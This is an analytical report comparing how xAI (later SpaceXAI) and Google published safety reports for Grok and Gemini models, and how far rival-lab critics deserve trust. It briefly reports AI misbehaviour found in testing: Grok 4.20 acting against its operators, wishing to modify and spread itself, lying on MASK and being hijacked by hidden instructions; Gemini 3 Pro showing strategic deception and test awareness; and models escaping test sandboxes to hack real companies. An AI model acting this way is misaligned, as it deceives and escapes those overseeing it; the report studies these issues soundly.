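It happened again in September, when xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gave a rate of 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without it. xAI found that instructing the model to be truthful would cut these rates to 21 and 54 percent, but it left the instruction out of the model's standard setup and advised developers to add it where truthfulness mattered. Grok 4 Fast was a general model, so xAI could not use the excuse about coding. As before, it reported the numbers without mentioning the limit.

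### How long each report took

The table gives the publication lag for each release. A range means the exact date of the release or the report is uncertain.

| Model | First public release | Date on the report | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | About 0 |
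| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | About 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 |
| Grok 4.20 for developers | March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7–37 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | 0–5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

xAI's punctuality in late 2025 did not last. Users of the Grok 4.20 beta waited a week longer for a report than users of Grok 4 had. xAI might argue that a beta is not a finished release, and the lag is shorter if one counts from March. But members of the public were already using the model in February, and any dangerous abilities it had were available to them then.

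SpaceX acquired xAI in February, and the company now trades as SpaceXAI. In July, Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, on the news site Forkast, that Grok 4.5 had no card. This was probably correct at launch, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release on 8 July and the card is dated 14 July. SpaceXAI also hosts another version of the card with an added chapter on engineering, so it evidently revised the document.

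A month later, Forkast made a less well-supported claim, reporting that Grok 4.6 was the second model in a row to ship without a card. SpaceXAI dated the Grok 4.6 card 12 August, the same date its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives for the model's arrival on the European market. The printed date alone is weak evidence of when the card appeared, as the August 2025 edits to the Grok 4 card show. But the Grok 4.6 card's change log lists corrections made on 17 August, so the card must have appeared within five days of launch. Forkast could still be right if SpaceXAI posted the card a day or two after the date on its cover.

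Grok 4.7, the most recent release, matters more than the last few because it has a new and larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) advertises the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". It is unclear whether a model card accompanied Grok 4.7 or Grok 4.3, an earlier release that appears in Google Cloud's list of Grok models.

### What the 2026 reports contain

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the late one from April, is the most searching of the company's reports. It includes an automated alignment audit, in which one AI system invents situations that might tempt Grok to misbehave. xAI built the auditing tool on Petri, which Anthropic had published, so in this case a competitor's research had a direct effect on how xAI tests its models.

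The audit produced several unfavorable results, most of which xAI would have left out if it had wanted only good publicity. When the instructions that set up a conversation encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied 32 percent of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. It sometimes acted against the people operating it when it found evidence that they were doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village, though it did so less than earlier models. Asked what it would do with no duties or constraints, it expressed a desire to modify itself and to spread. Hidden instructions hijacked it in 33 percent of attempts on AgentDojo, far more often than they hijacked Grok 4.

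The card also states, wrongly, that Grok 4.20 does worse than humans on a test of genetic cloning. Its own table gives the model 67 percent and humans 60. The same sentence, with a different model's name, appears in the Grok 4.1 card, where it was true. xAI seems to have copied the sentence without checking it against the new results.

The July and August cards are longer but have a different purpose. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is mainly about what the model can do, as SpaceXAI acknowledges in the introduction. About eight of its 22 pages cover cyberattacks, weapons, refusals and behaviour, while most of the others compare Grok with its rivals at coding and office work. The card no longer includes the alignment audit. It adds one useful test, of how well the model can help build its own successors, but SpaceXAI presents this as a selling point and does not discuss the risks.

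Its treatment of biology also changed. In 2025 biology was the area of highest concern because of a 60 percent score on the virology test. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 percent, but SpaceXAI called the model's dangerous knowledge "solid but sub-threshold". The card does not give the threshold or the experts' average. Improved filters and the similar abilities of rival models may justify the calmer judgement, but the company does not make that argument.

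SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the company's safety framework for the thresholds, but the framework no longer gives numbers. xAI kept both of its 2025 limits when it rewrote the framework in December 2025. The version in force since 30 June 2026 replaces them with a process of reviewing "risk tiers" and making an overall judgement. Some flexibility is reasonable, given how poor the MASK limit was, but nobody outside the company can now catch it exceeding a limit, as Stein-Perlman did in 2025.

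The MASK results show how hard it has become to follow even a single measure from one card to the next.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test | Limit of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK | Met |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK | Broken |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK | Broken without reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK | Met |
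| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK | Met |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | No longer in force |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | No longer in force |

Grok's measured rate of lying fell almost to zero, but much of the fall could come from the grading. MASK-Rectified does not count a false answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible, because a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant may know that it is acting. But SpaceXAI did not publish a score on the original test for either model, so the effect of the new grading is unknown. xAI also did not explain how it had modified the test for Grok 4.20.

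The Grok 4.6 card is better than its predecessor in some ways. It lists both models' safety scores side by side, including those that got worse. For example, Grok 4.6 complied with 3.9 percent of the attacks in one public set of jailbreaks, compared with 1.5 percent for Grok 4.5. In the change log, SpaceXAI acknowledges errors in four sets of results, including MASK and self-harm, but omits the original figures. SpaceXAI also compared its models' hacking ability with competitors' more fairly. In the July card, it gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of zero on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws, because the model had refused to take part. In August, it used results that its rivals had published for their models without safeguards. Opus 4.8's score rose to 78.1 percent, and Grok 4.5, which had been first of three in July, was now behind GPT-5.5.

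### Who tested the models from outside

xAI says little about outside testers in any of these reports. After it removed the British institute's name, the Grok 4 card cited an anonymous third party. The Grok 4.1 card mentions no outside testers. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave unnamed evaluators an early version and asked them to look for deception and scheming as well as weak refusals. This was a real advance in scope, and it seems to have happened before the final version was ready. But the card does not report what they found.

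The Grok 4.5 card mentions no outside safety testing. For Grok 4.6, unnamed evaluators received a version without safeguards, and SpaceXAI reports that they "corroborated" its results on hacking. SpaceXAI ends the card by thanking 14 organizations by name, but nearly all of them measured how well the model writes code, designs parts or does office work. The exception is Scale AI, a data and testing company, which tested whether Grok refuses requests about radiological and nuclear weapons.

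SpaceXAI is willing to name outsiders and print their scores, including scores that put Grok behind its rivals. There can be good reasons to treat safety testers differently, since some work for governments and some of their findings could help attackers. But a company can still state how long the testers had or what kind of problem they found.

### Whether xAI's practice improved

The clearest improvement is that xAI now reports on more of its models. Before August 2025 it had released several generations of Grok without safety results, and over the next year it published reports on at least seven models. Marks's description of a company that does not document its findings was accurate when he wrote it but is now out of date. The European Union's new rules for AI companies may also have prompted the change, and xAI noted in the Grok 4 card that it was reporting on versions available in the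 EU.

xAI also began publishing its reports closer to launch, though this improvement was less consistent. Four of the six reports after the first came out at or near launch. The two clear delays were for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, both important releases, so xAI does not yet require a finished model card before launch.

The content of xAI's disclosures improved until April 2026 and then got somewhat worse. The Grok 4.20 card examines the model's behaviour in more depth than the Grok 4 card does, while the two summer cards have more numbers but no alignment audit. It has also become harder to check whether the company follows its framework. Outside testing has improved least. In July 2025, xAI had published nothing about who tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. In August 2026, it acknowledged that outsiders had tested Grok 4.6's hacking skills but did not name them.

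## Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its later releases

Google had a similar dispute in spring 2025, a few months before Grok 4 came out. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without a safety report, and published the missing information in stages over the next twelve weeks. The case is a useful comparison with xAI's because most of the visible pressure came from people outside the AI labs, including journalists, policy experts, campaigners and eventually British lawmakers. None of the critics whom reporters quoted worked for a competing lab, though researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic may have complained on X without a reporter noticing, and Marks mentioned Google in passing that July.

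### The launch and the first complaints

Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, announced the model on 25 March. In *Gemini 2.5*, its chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), called this first version "experimental" but wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Developers and companies could try it immediately in Google AI Studio, a website for building with Google's models, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. The post covers the model's reasoning, coding and the length of text it can handle, but does not mention safety.

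Within days, the AI newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". Its writer argued that without a report, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model for serious dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons, and Google was advertising a model that outperformed theirs. Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* that Google had shared just as little about Gemini 2.0. He thought the silence was both irresponsible and bad marketing.

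Google had not replied to Transformer before the newsletter came out, but on 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that a report was "forthcoming" and that Google had run development and "assurance" evaluations before the release. In assurance evaluations, staff from outside the team that built the model check its behavior, including whether it follows Google's content rules. The statement, as Nolan and Kahn quote it, does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities.

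When their article appeared a week later, Google had still not published the model card. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told them that companies unable to keep even their most basic promises were releasing models too quickly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later.

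### What the April card left out

Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework but gives no results from them. In it, Google promises a separate report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon".

The report's safety results all come from five automated tests of everyday behaviour, which compare the model with an older one, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model's text answers broke Google's content rules less often, by 3.6 percentage points. Google does not give either model's actual rate, so readers cannot tell whether such answers were common or rare. Google lists the model's main safety limitations as refusing too many harmless requests and sounding "preachy" when it refuses. The capability scores fill a whole page and include models from OpenAI, Anthropic,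 xAI and DeepSeek.

Bankston called the card "meager" and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" in a thread on X. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported the thread the next day. He suggested that the results were missing either because Google had not finished its safety tests before the launch, or even by mid-April, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding them until every user had access. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only "once per model family", because a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model.

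*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) summarizes similar complaints from two other policy experts. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that Google had given too little information for anyone to check whether it was keeping its promises. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. According to Gülen, they also objected that the card never mentions the Frontier Safety Framework. The card does mention it in one line of a list, but gives no results there, so the mistake makes little difference to their argument.

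Google's changes to the model card give some support to Bankston's first explanation. In April, Google listed the framework tests among the evaluations it had done "prior to release." In May, it removed those words and moved the framework tests to their own section, where it explained that tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google may have released the new model partly on the strength of its predecessor's results and finished testing it afterwards, or the changes may have been only editorial. Google has the dates of the tests but did not include them in either version.

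### The results that came in May and June

Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, dated 9 May, is more than twice as long as the first version, and over half of it concerns severe risks. Google may have published some of this material slightly earlier, since the company mentions correcting a chart and updating results in the section on those risks. Outsiders therefore waited at most 45 days for the dangerous-capability results, about as long as they later waited for xAI's results on Grok 4.

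Google's framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google also sets an alert threshold below each level to get a warning well in advance. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. It solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new hacking benchmark, which Google had set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Critics had wanted this sort of finding in the April card, and the public had been using the model for weeks before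 the finding appeared.

The biology results were less alarming. The model gave more accurate and detailed answers than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently get a user through the hardest stages of making a biological weapon. To test for chemical weapons risks, Google's staff asked the model multiple-choice questions about chemistry but left open-ended ones to outside testers, whose findings Google did not publish.

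Google also recalculated its everyday safety scores with new tests. In April, it had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on Gemini 1.5 Pro by 4.2 percentage points on questions about images. The new tests put the same model's improvement at 0.8 points, while its improvement on text questions nearly doubled to 7.0. Google warned readers not to compare the two sets of figures, but such large changes suggest that the April scores, the only safety results in that model card, were not very informative.

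The revised card also covered an improved version of the model, which Kilpatrick (2025) had announced on 6 May in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. Google repeated only some of its hacking tests on this version. For the other severe risks, it relied on the March results, which its framework allows when a model has stayed below an alert threshold.

Google's long technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 84 days after the launch, though some press accounts put it in late June. Google revised the model card again on 27 June. The report covers the whole model family, including the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also had no report in April. It describes the models' design, training, performance and safety evaluations. Google argues that the 2.5 models give safer answers than their predecessors without lecturing users or refusing useful requests. The report gives much more detail about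 how Google built Gemini, but the May card had already filled the most serious gap, the missing results on weapons and hacking.

### Whether "experimental" was a good excuse

A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had broken any promise. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not yet a finished product. According to Gülen, Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. In the April card, Google promised to publish the next report sometime after the 2.5 series became generally available.

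Google had applied the same reasoning earlier to Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's running list, *Model cards*, has no card for that model, and Google says in a footnote that it was released "as an experimental model only". Under this policy, the public could use a leading model for months and never see a safety report on it.

The defence is reasonable for the long technical report. A company that is still changing a model would have to keep rewriting it, and Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro within six weeks. Google also limited how much people could use the early version, which would have made large-scale misuse a little harder.

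Calling the model experimental is a poor defence for withholding safety results. People can misuse a model whether or not its maker calls it finished, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to developers, businesses and paying subscribers from the first day. By mid-April Google was also making it widely available to American college students. Google launched the model as "Experimental", called it "Preview" in the April model card, and renamed it "Experimental" in May so that the newer version could be "Preview". The White House promise that Google signed contains no explicit exception for experiments.

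The best evidence against the excuse is that Google published detailed dangerous-capability results in May, while the model was still a preview and more than a month before the technical report. Google could have published them in March if the tests were finished, and if they weren't, the label does not explain why it had already released the model to the public.

### The letter from British lawmakers

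On 29 August, a cross-party group of 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organized the letter, and its members emailed their representatives to ask for signatures. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary who signed the letter, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treat safety commitments as optional.

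The lawmakers based their case on the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it. With the first request, they challenged Google's argument that an experimental release didn't count as deployment. Google could not have made that argument if it had accepted their definition in March.

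Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It also named the UK AI Security Institute among the testers of its models, including Gemini 2.5. It had not answered *Fortune* on that subject in April. Google did not agree to any of the three requests in the statement that the two outlets quoted.

The letter came ten weeks after the technical report, so it cannot have prompted anything Google had already published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its complaint about a "minimal" model card was also out of date, since that description fit the April version much better than the May one. Google was not the worst offender that summer either, as xAI had published its first model card only nine days before the letter. But Google DeepMind is based in London, so British lawmakers had a stronger claim to an answer from it than from xAI.

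### The reports on Gemini 3 Pro

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025 and dated the model card the same day. That month it also published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a 25-page document entirely about severe risks. In it, Google says it tests for these risks before, or at least in connection with, "the first external deployment" of a new frontier model, but the wording does not set an exact deadline. The rule has no exception for experimental versions.

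The report is much more informative than the April card. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest hacking challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6, and it again crossed the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack. It solved none, so Google concluded that it was still below the critical level. In a manipulation study with 610 people, the model was by most measures better than written arguments at changing beliefs and behaviour, but no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

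Google also published unfavorable findings about the model. Outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at acting covertly or understanding its own situation. An appendix describes transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro recognized that it was in an artificial environment. In one training transcript, apparently frustrated by a situation that made no sense, it wrote "My trust in reality is fading".

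The report does not name the outside testers, and Mowshowitz found this omission hard to understand. He argued that if the testers were named, they could at least confirm Google's basic account on the day of release. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the organizations that test its models, including Gemini 3, but did not say which results were theirs.

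Google had also changed how it judges danger. In its May 2025 blog post *Gemini 2.5*, Google said it was holding back Deep Think, a slower and more powerful mode, to allow "extra time" for safety tests. It published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on 1 August. Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Google rewrote its framework in September, and under the new version Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold.

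Google said the new framework estimates how much harm a model would add in the real world, while the old one mainly measured what the model could do. Added harm is sensible to measure, and Google kept its safeguards in place despite the lower rating. But Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as earlier models on the virology test and better on a test of genetic cloning, so the lower rating probably reflects the new method more than a weaker model.

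The new definitions are also harder to check. In May 2025, a model reached the critical level for cyberattacks if it could cut an attacker's costs to a tenth or less. By November, it had to provide enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", with no figure for either the help or the harm. xAI made a similar change when it dropped its numerical limits in 2026.

### The Deep Think update of February 2026

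When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, it held back Gemini 3's Deep Think mode for further safety tests, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. Google later released the mode to users, followed by a major upgrade on 12 February 2026. The upgraded version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

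Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which accompanied the upgrade, contains only capability scores, such as results on olympiad problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Google published no new safety evaluation. However, its framework requires a further risk assessment when an updated model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase.

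The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked Google about this. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

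A week after the upgrade, on 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start, and that for seven days people were using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of the old one. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the Deep Think upgrade as the new model's technical foundation, which supports the inference. Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so its first answer may have been true in a loose sense. It would still have been misleading, because the new model was different enough for Google to give it a full evaluation.

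Google says in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that this evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The evaluation covered five areas of risk, which would be a lot to start and finish in a week. Google's second answer is therefore believable, and it probably had many of the results when it released the upgrade. If so, it tested Deep Think in time but published the results a week late. The framework's rule, as Google states it, requires an assessment but not its publication, so Google may have technically complied.

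The results were mostly reassuring. The model reached no critical level, and Deep Think was less effective for hacking than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the extra computation. The delay therefore probably did little harm, though outsiders could not have known that on 12 February. Google revised its framework in April to set out more clearly when and how it reassesses new versions, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It is unclear whether the Deep Think dispute influenced that change.

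### How Google's timing and content changed

The table lists what Google published for each release and how long it took.

| Release | First public availability | Safety document | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, 16 April | 22 |
| | | Dangerous-capability results, by 9 May | Up to 45 |
| | | Technical report, 17 June | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated preview | 6 May 2025 | Revised card, 9 May | 3 |
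| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Model card, 18 November | 0 |
| | | Report on severe risks, November | 0–12 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | Covered in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, 19 February | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Model card, 19 February | 0 |

Google's timing clearly improved. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a developer preview but published a model card with dangerous-capability results the same day, so it no longer treats preview status as a reason to wait. Google improved with little visible criticism from rival labs, while xAI, which did face such criticism, was less consistent. The comparison is rough because Google is a much larger company and had published safety reports for years before the dispute, but it suggests that a lab can start reporting on time without rivals shaming it in public.

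The content of Google's reports improved a great deal up to November 2025 and then became thinner. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card is nine pages long and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro documents for the training data, known limitations and safeguards. It covers each severe risk in a paragraph or two, though some deserved more space. For instance, Google reports that the model succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model could reliably pass. These tests measure whether a model can understand and alter the conditions it runs under, and Gemini 3 Pro's weakness in this area was one of Google's reasons for not worrying about deception by that model. Google says the new model was inconsistent on the other tests and stayed below the alert threshold, but it gives no overall score. It also says hacking ability increased, without saying by how much, and it reports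 no findings from outside testers.

A shorter card makes sense for an update if the full report on the earlier model still applies, but less so when the update more than doubles a score on a reasoning test. Coverage of Deep Think also got worse, since the Gemini 2.5 version had its own card and the Gemini 3 version does not appear in Google's list.

As of July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was still the only model with a full safety report on Google DeepMind's page about its framework. The company has continued to publish cards, and its list goes up to Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated 13 October 2026. The list gives only the date Google last updated each card, so readers can't tell from it which of the newer cards were ready on launch day.

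## Why researchers criticise a competitor, and how far to trust them

Google's best-known critics in 2025 were outsiders, but xAI's worked for its competitors. Al-Sibai quotes one of them, Boaz Barak of OpenAI, as saying that he had not wanted to post about Grok's safety because he worked at a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". Readers had no way to confirm this, and because OpenAI sells a chatbot that competes with Grok, they could reasonably wonder whether Barak was protecting the public or his employer's sales. Even an honest denial is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own motives.

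### What lab researchers know, and what gets in the way

Unlike most journalists and campaigners, a safety researcher at a rival lab who has worked on dangerous-capability evaluations knows roughly how long they take, which steps a company is tempted to skip, and whether an excuse for a late report is plausible.

Lab researchers also often know the people they are criticising, because staff move between companies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, and that before any of the three joined OpenAI, they had started a paper with people from across the industry on monitoring how models reason. Jacob Coxon did training research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he could compare the two from experience, and an accused company can't easily dismiss a critic like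 that as ignorant. In *Anthropic researcher resigns*, Nolan (2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first".

But researchers also have reason to stay quiet if they have friends at the other company or might want to work there one day. Barak may have praised xAI's scientists and engineers simply to be fair, but people also write this way about colleagues they expect to meet again.

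Researchers' financial interests mostly favour criticising a rival, since employees who own shares gain when it loses customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. But one post about a missing model card can hardly change a company's value, so loyalty is probably a stronger influence than financial calculation. People who work at a lab usually think well of it, and they hear more about its rivals' failings than about its own.

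Employers can also make researchers cautious. Miles Brundage, who led an OpenAI team on preparing for very advanced AI, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers two related disputes from the same year, one over agreements that barred former staff from criticising OpenAI and one over a letter asking for a way for employees to act if their lab endangers safety. More recently, Windows Central described the farewell message of Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who thought his team at OpenAI was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dismissed the claim.

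These disputes all concerned what people could say about their own employer or its technology. Posting about a competitor is much safer, so the public probably hears too much about rivals' faults and too little about the faults researchers see at their own labs.

Finally, a critic's own company may have done something similar to what they are criticising. OpenAI had released Deep Research weeks before its system card in early 2025, so Barak would have embarrassed his employer by arguing that a report must appear on launch day. He argued instead that a lab should publish at least a model card with some evaluations, a standard OpenAI met. Nothing suggests he chose it cynically. But a critic with a stake in the outcome can choose a standard more freely than they can state facts, so the standard deserves more suspicion.

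### When a biased critic is worth believing

To judge how much a criticism proves, a reader can compare two probabilities: how likely the critic would be to make it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts the comparison this way:

odds after the criticism = odds before it × (chance of the criticism if the report is missing ÷ chance of the criticism if it is not)

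Suppose, for illustration, that companies release 1,000 major models and 200 of them have no safety report. A researcher at a rival lab complains about 30 percent of the missing reports, since most people keep quiet most of the time. The researcher also wrongly complains about 1 percent of the 800 models that do have a report. That makes 60 correct complaints and 8 false ones, so hearing a complaint should raise someone's confidence that the report is missing from 20 percent to about 88 percent.

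If the researcher badly wants to embarrass the rival and complains twice as often in both cases, there are 120 correct complaints and 16 false ones, so 88 percent of the complaints are still correct. Eagerness to criticise makes a critic less reliable only if it increases the rate of false complaints by a larger factor than the rate of correct ones.

That is unlikely to happen with a missing report, because the accused company can embarrass the critic by posting a link to the report. It is much more likely when nobody outside the company can check. Suppose the accusation is that a company ran no safety tests, and that this is also true of 200 models in 1,000. The rival makes the accusation in 30 percent of the cases where it is true. But because the rival is tempted to think the worst of a competitor and runs little risk of exposure, it also makes the accusation in 15 percent of the cases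 where it is false. That gives 60 correct accusations and 120 false ones. A reader should then be only 33 percent sure that an accusation is correct, even though the researcher is just as willing as before to make a true one.

Readers can also search the company's website for a report themselves. Suppose they overlook it 2 percent of the time when there is one, and always find nothing when there isn't. The table compares two people who hear the original complaint and then search, one who trusts the critic's record and one who ignores everything the critic says.

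| Estimated chance that the report is missing | Trusts the critic | Ignores the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the complaint | 20% | 20% |
| After the complaint | 88% | 20% |
| After searching and finding nothing | Over 99% | 93% |

The two disagree by 68 percentage points before the search and by about 7 after it. The critic still helped the sceptic, who might never have thought to search without the criticism.

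Anyone could check Marks's statement that xAI had published no documentation of its safety tests, so his job at Anthropic hardly mattered. xAI's adviser Hendrycks denied the further suggestion that xAI had not done any testing. Marks's job mattered much more there, because readers had only the two men's word to go on.

A rival researcher's silence is weak evidence that a model has a report. In the same example, the researcher says nothing about 932 models, and 140 of them have no report, so silence lowers the chance of a missing report only from 20 to 15 percent. Reporters quoted no rival researcher on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though its report was missing.

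Motives affect which true things people choose to say. A researcher who criticises only competitors could be right every time and still leave readers with a false impression of which companies are worst. Checking each complaint won't correct that impression unless the reader also looks up the companies that nobody has complained about.

### Whether safety warnings are good for business

By 2026 critics were accusing the large labs of a broader kind of self-interest. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would help only them. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download,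 are eroding their commercial advantage.

A company's public concern about safety can serve its commercial interests. A large company can afford the staff to test models and write two hundred pages about the results, while a small competitor may not be able to. A rule requiring everyone to do so would therefore cost the large company proportionally less, whatever its reasons for supporting the rule. A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also tells customers that the product is powerful.

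The evidence that the warnings are sincere is stronger, though. Coxon, who wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", insisted that this was not a marketing stunt and that executives express more fear in private than in the press. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that he gave up money by leaving Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer had a reason to inflate its value. VandeHei and Allen talked to dozens of people inside the two companies for months and found them increasingly frightened.

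Researchers also had this worry before the commercial circumstances that supposedly explain it. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from advances in AI at 5 percent. That was well before either company planned to go public. Brundage even gave the suspicion of hype as a reason for leaving OpenAI, since he expected people to take the same warnings more seriously from someone outside the industry.

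A sincere warning can still be wrong, and the policy it supports can still be unfair. Someone can honestly fear AI and also support the version of a law that happens to suit their employer. VandeHei and Allen take the warnings seriously but concede that they are "impossible to validate or appraise". Readers have to rely heavily on the speaker when they judge a forecast of extinction, as they do with the accusation of secret negligence. The demand for a model card doesn't depend on the forecast, because a person who thinks the danger is exaggerated can still see whether a company published the tests it promised to publish.

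Disputes about governance, meaning who controls a company and what restrains them, have little to do with whether the company publishes its test results. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI discussed Anthropic's governance in a public post in June 2026. Some facts about governance are on record, such as who sits on a board. But whether the board would stop a profitable release is a prediction about how people would act under pressure, and the motives of both the critic and those who reply matter much more there than they do for recorded facts. A well-governed company can still publish a poor safety report, and the reverse is also possible, so evidence about one shouldn't be used to judge the other.

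### What researchers say about their own employer

One test of a critic's fairness is whether they apply the same standard to their own lab. Anthropic's researchers had a chance to do this when Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, because he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

Two of them supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said that the AI developers did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and were not clearly on track to have one. Marks, the critic of Grok 4, wrote in a separate thread that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned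 they are".

Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity. By Nolan's account of the thread, he said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers can only "nudge" models toward better behaviour. He also mentioned models from several developers that had recently broken out of secure test environments and hacked real companies. He did not limit this to Anthropic's rivals, and models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in the real world.

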